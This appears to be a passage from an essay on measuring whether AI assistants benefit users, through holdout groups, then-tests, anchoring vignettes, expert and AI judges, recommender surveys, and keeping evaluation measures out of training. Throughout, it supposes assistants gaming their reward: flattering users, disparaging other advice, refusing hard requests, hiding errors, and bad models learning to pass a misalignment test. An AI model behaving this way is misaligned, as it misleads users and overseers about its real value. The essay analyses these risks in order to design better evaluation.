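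| | Old assistant's answers | New assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout, still on the old assistant | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Users of the new assistant | 4.3 | 4.4 |

Both groups rate the new answers 0.1 points higher, so only 0.1 of the 0.5-point gain comes from the answers. The other 0.4 comes from the users, who now rate everything more generously. If users of the new assistant had instead rated the old answers 3.9 and the new ones 4.4, they would have acquired a taste for something in the new answers, though the table can't show whether that taste is an improvement.

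Google has used a live version of this comparison. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) tested whether search advertisements change people's willingness to click on later ones. They showed two groups different advertisements for months, then switched both groups to the same system. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen before.

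That design gives no result until the end, so the researchers added a second one. Each day, they showed the new system to a new random sample of users who normally had the old one, and compared them with people who had used the new system all along. The two groups saw the same thing that day but had different histories. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell to a new level because of the quality of the advertisements they had already seen or clicked. Google then halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search results. These studies are good evidence that a deployed product can change how its users respond, though a habit of ignoring advertisements is very different from a change in values.

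Such studies usually take about three months. They are harder to run on an assistant with a memory, because two groups with different histories get different systems unless the company clears what it has stored about them. Microsoft uses another method, which estimates how users adapt during an experiment. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) warns that seasonal changes can be mistaken for adaptation under this method, although it describes large errors as rare.

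Researchers who use a holdout group must still choose which outcome to compare. Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of advertisements since 2013. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited 53,166 users in 2022, some from this group and some who saw advertisements, and measured how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. Users who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on the site, but the median amount was about the same in both groups, at $31.04 with advertisements and $31.95 without. Time spent may be a poor guide to value, or the study may have missed a real difference, since it could only detect gaps of about $3 or more.

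A company that compared its groups by return visits would count dependence as an improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms also use comparisons with holdouts to set goals for their teams, which gives the teams an incentive to raise whatever measure the comparison uses, even if users don't benefit.

A company can also vary single features of answers at random. For example, it could remove the opening compliment from one answer in a hundred. As in the paired-answer test proposed earlier, the gap in ratings between answers with and without compliments shows how much users care about flattery. If the gap is wider among long-standing users than among newcomers, people may have come to value compliments more, or those who dislike them may have left. The test is easy to run, but it covers only features that somebody thought to vary. If developers subtracted the effect of compliments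 from the reward, training could reinforce another kind of flattery instead.

### Correcting for a moving standard

A researcher without a comparison group can ask people to judge the past by their present standard. This retrospective baseline is called the then-test.

Suppose a user rates her assistant's advice 4 out of 5 in January and 4 again in June. These ratings suggest that nothing has changed. In June, the researcher also asks her to rate the January advice again, and she gives it a 3. By her present standard, the advice has improved from 3 to 4. The drop in her rating of the January advice, from 4 to 3, shows that she has also become stricter.

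The then-test relies on memory, and people tend to reconstruct the past from how they feel now and what they assume has happened. Someone who expects to have benefited may therefore remember a worse start. An AI company could reduce this problem by showing the user January's answers again. But by June she knows how the quarrel ended, so her new rating would reflect hindsight as well as any change in her standard. Training on the corrected improvement would also reward an assistant for making the past look bad, for example by often telling users how far they have come.

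Anchoring vignettes are short, fixed descriptions that people rate on the same scale as their own case. Suppose a user rates both a described conversation and her own assistant 3 in January, then rates both 4 in June. The description hasn't changed, so its higher rating shows that she has become more lenient. The assistant's rating rose by the same amount, so the assistant has not improved relative to the description. If she had given the assistant a 5 in June, one point of its two-point rise would remain after subtracting the description's one-point rise.

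This correction assumes that she judges her own assistant by the standard she applies to the description, although she may be more forgiving of an assistant she likes. It also assumes that she understands the description the same way both times, which fails if her idea of good advice has changed. If she gives both the assistant and the description a 5, the ratings don't show any difference between them. An assistant trained on the corrected score could raise it by making users think less of the described conversations, perhaps by disparaging other sources of advice.

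### Records, experts and AI judges

Some benefits can be checked against records. A booking database shows whether a ticket exists, whatever the customer believes, so it reveals failures like the ones customers thanked Kongsilp's agents for. Measuring a benefit that isn't recorded, such as a reconciliation with a brother, would take follow-up questions, and also a comparison group, because the reconciliation might have happened without the assistant. Gathering such facts also intrudes on people's privacy. An assistant trained on recorded success could raise its success rate by turning away difficult requests.

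Independent experts can recognise bad advice even when the user is grateful for it. Because their time is expensive, a company would probably use them to check a cheaper source of feedback. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this arrangement in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using language models that learned to write short stories or plans for research experiments. A weak reward model scored most of the work, and stronger language models standing in for experts graded a small part of it, so the experiments don't test human judgment.

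When a model trained only on the weak scores, its expert grades rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps. In one version, Ye and Benton collected about 100 expert grades after every 50 steps to decide when to stop training. A more successful version retrained the reward model on new expert comments at regular intervals. For research plans, this matched training directly on expert grades while using a tenth as many.

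Expert grades can also be over-optimised. When the researchers trained the models directly on these grades for too long, the output lost its variety, and they had to stop training early.

Language models are the cheapest independent judges, but they miss errors that users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions. One kind of error removed a condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer with or without a simulated user's comment explaining the error.

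| | Errors fixed without feedback | Errors fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |

The last column covers only cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the error and the other revision didn't. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, should always have preferred the fixed answer, but it often chose the other or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it was biased towards changes of style. They also found that models judge less accurately when they can't correct the error themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash compared Qwen's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72% for errors it could fix only with feedback.

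The results for real conversations are much less certain. Another model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check on these conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

This is a good argument against replacing users with AI judges, because a user who runs the database command finds out what it does, while a judge only reads it. But the feedback in these experiments consisted of corrections, which carry more information than a thumbs-down. On a smaller set of questions, telling Qwen only that its answer was wrong raised its success rate from 49% to 60%, while a full explanation raised it to 81%. A user who has been misled also sends no correction. If training penalised an assistant for every correction, the assistant could gain by making its errors harder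 to notice.

### Surveys on recommender platforms

Recommender companies have long used measures other than clicks. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a workshop with people from seven platforms, five of which were already using surveys about single posts, such as "Is this post worth your time?" A platform shows the question to a random sample of users, so the answers depend less on which users like to give feedback. It then trains a model to predict the answers it didn't collect. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Even so, when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

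These surveys have some of the same faults as ratings. Participants in the workshop said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey therefore offered mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently depending on whether they are asked if they like a post or if it is good for the world.

Surveys about a person's life in general come closer to measuring benefit, but they rarely detect an effect. Even large changes to ranking typically moved measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A study needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, compared with about 390 for an effect of 0.2. A small study that finds no effect on well-being is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

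Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily random survey that asks viewers how well a short Facebook video matches their interests. Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests were right in only 48.3% of the cases they picked out. A model trained on the survey raised this to 63.2%, and its predictions now help decide which videos people see. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

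In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, chose a survey question for how well it predicted behaviour. The question was how likely viewers were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted next-day visits raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, but asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time didn't help. Return visits are also an approval signal, so a question chosen because it predicts them is a less independent check on benefit. The team acknowledges that its 14-day test doesn't establish longer-run value to users.

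### Keeping a measure out of training

Meta trained its ranking on a survey question and then reported better answers to the same question. This showed that the training had worked, but it was weaker evidence that people were better off, because the system might have learned to please people in ways the question happened to reward. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness. A company should therefore keep at least one measure for evaluation only.

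Developers can still use that measure to decide which models to release. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why with a calculation that also applies to a test of whether an assistant benefits its users. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidate models are good, and a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. It then passes 9 good models and 9 bad ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If developers instead train every model to pass, and bad models can learn to pass without becoming good, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being good.

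Using the test to select a model is safer than training on it because selection doesn't change the candidates. Choosing one of 16 candidates can pass on at most 4 bits of information about the test to the released model, while training can pass on a little with each of thousands of updates. But selection costs more, since only 18 of the 100 candidates pass and the company must still pay to build the other 82. It can also make the test less reliable, because engineers who keep adjusting their methods until a model passes are in effect training on the test by hand.

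The rule has exceptions. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, points out that training on a measure can also produce more good models. Suppose training raises the share of good candidates from 10% to 50%, but also raises the share of bad models that pass the test from 10% to 45%. A model that passes has a 67% chance of being good, compared with 50% from selection alone. A company with several measures could train on some and keep the others for evaluation.

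Companies that make chatbots reported partial versions of these checks in 2026. Meta's chatbot team compared public and internal conversations, and Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a Claude model to grade conversations. The Claude model's grades didn't depend on users' approval, but it may have missed errors that the chatbot also missed.
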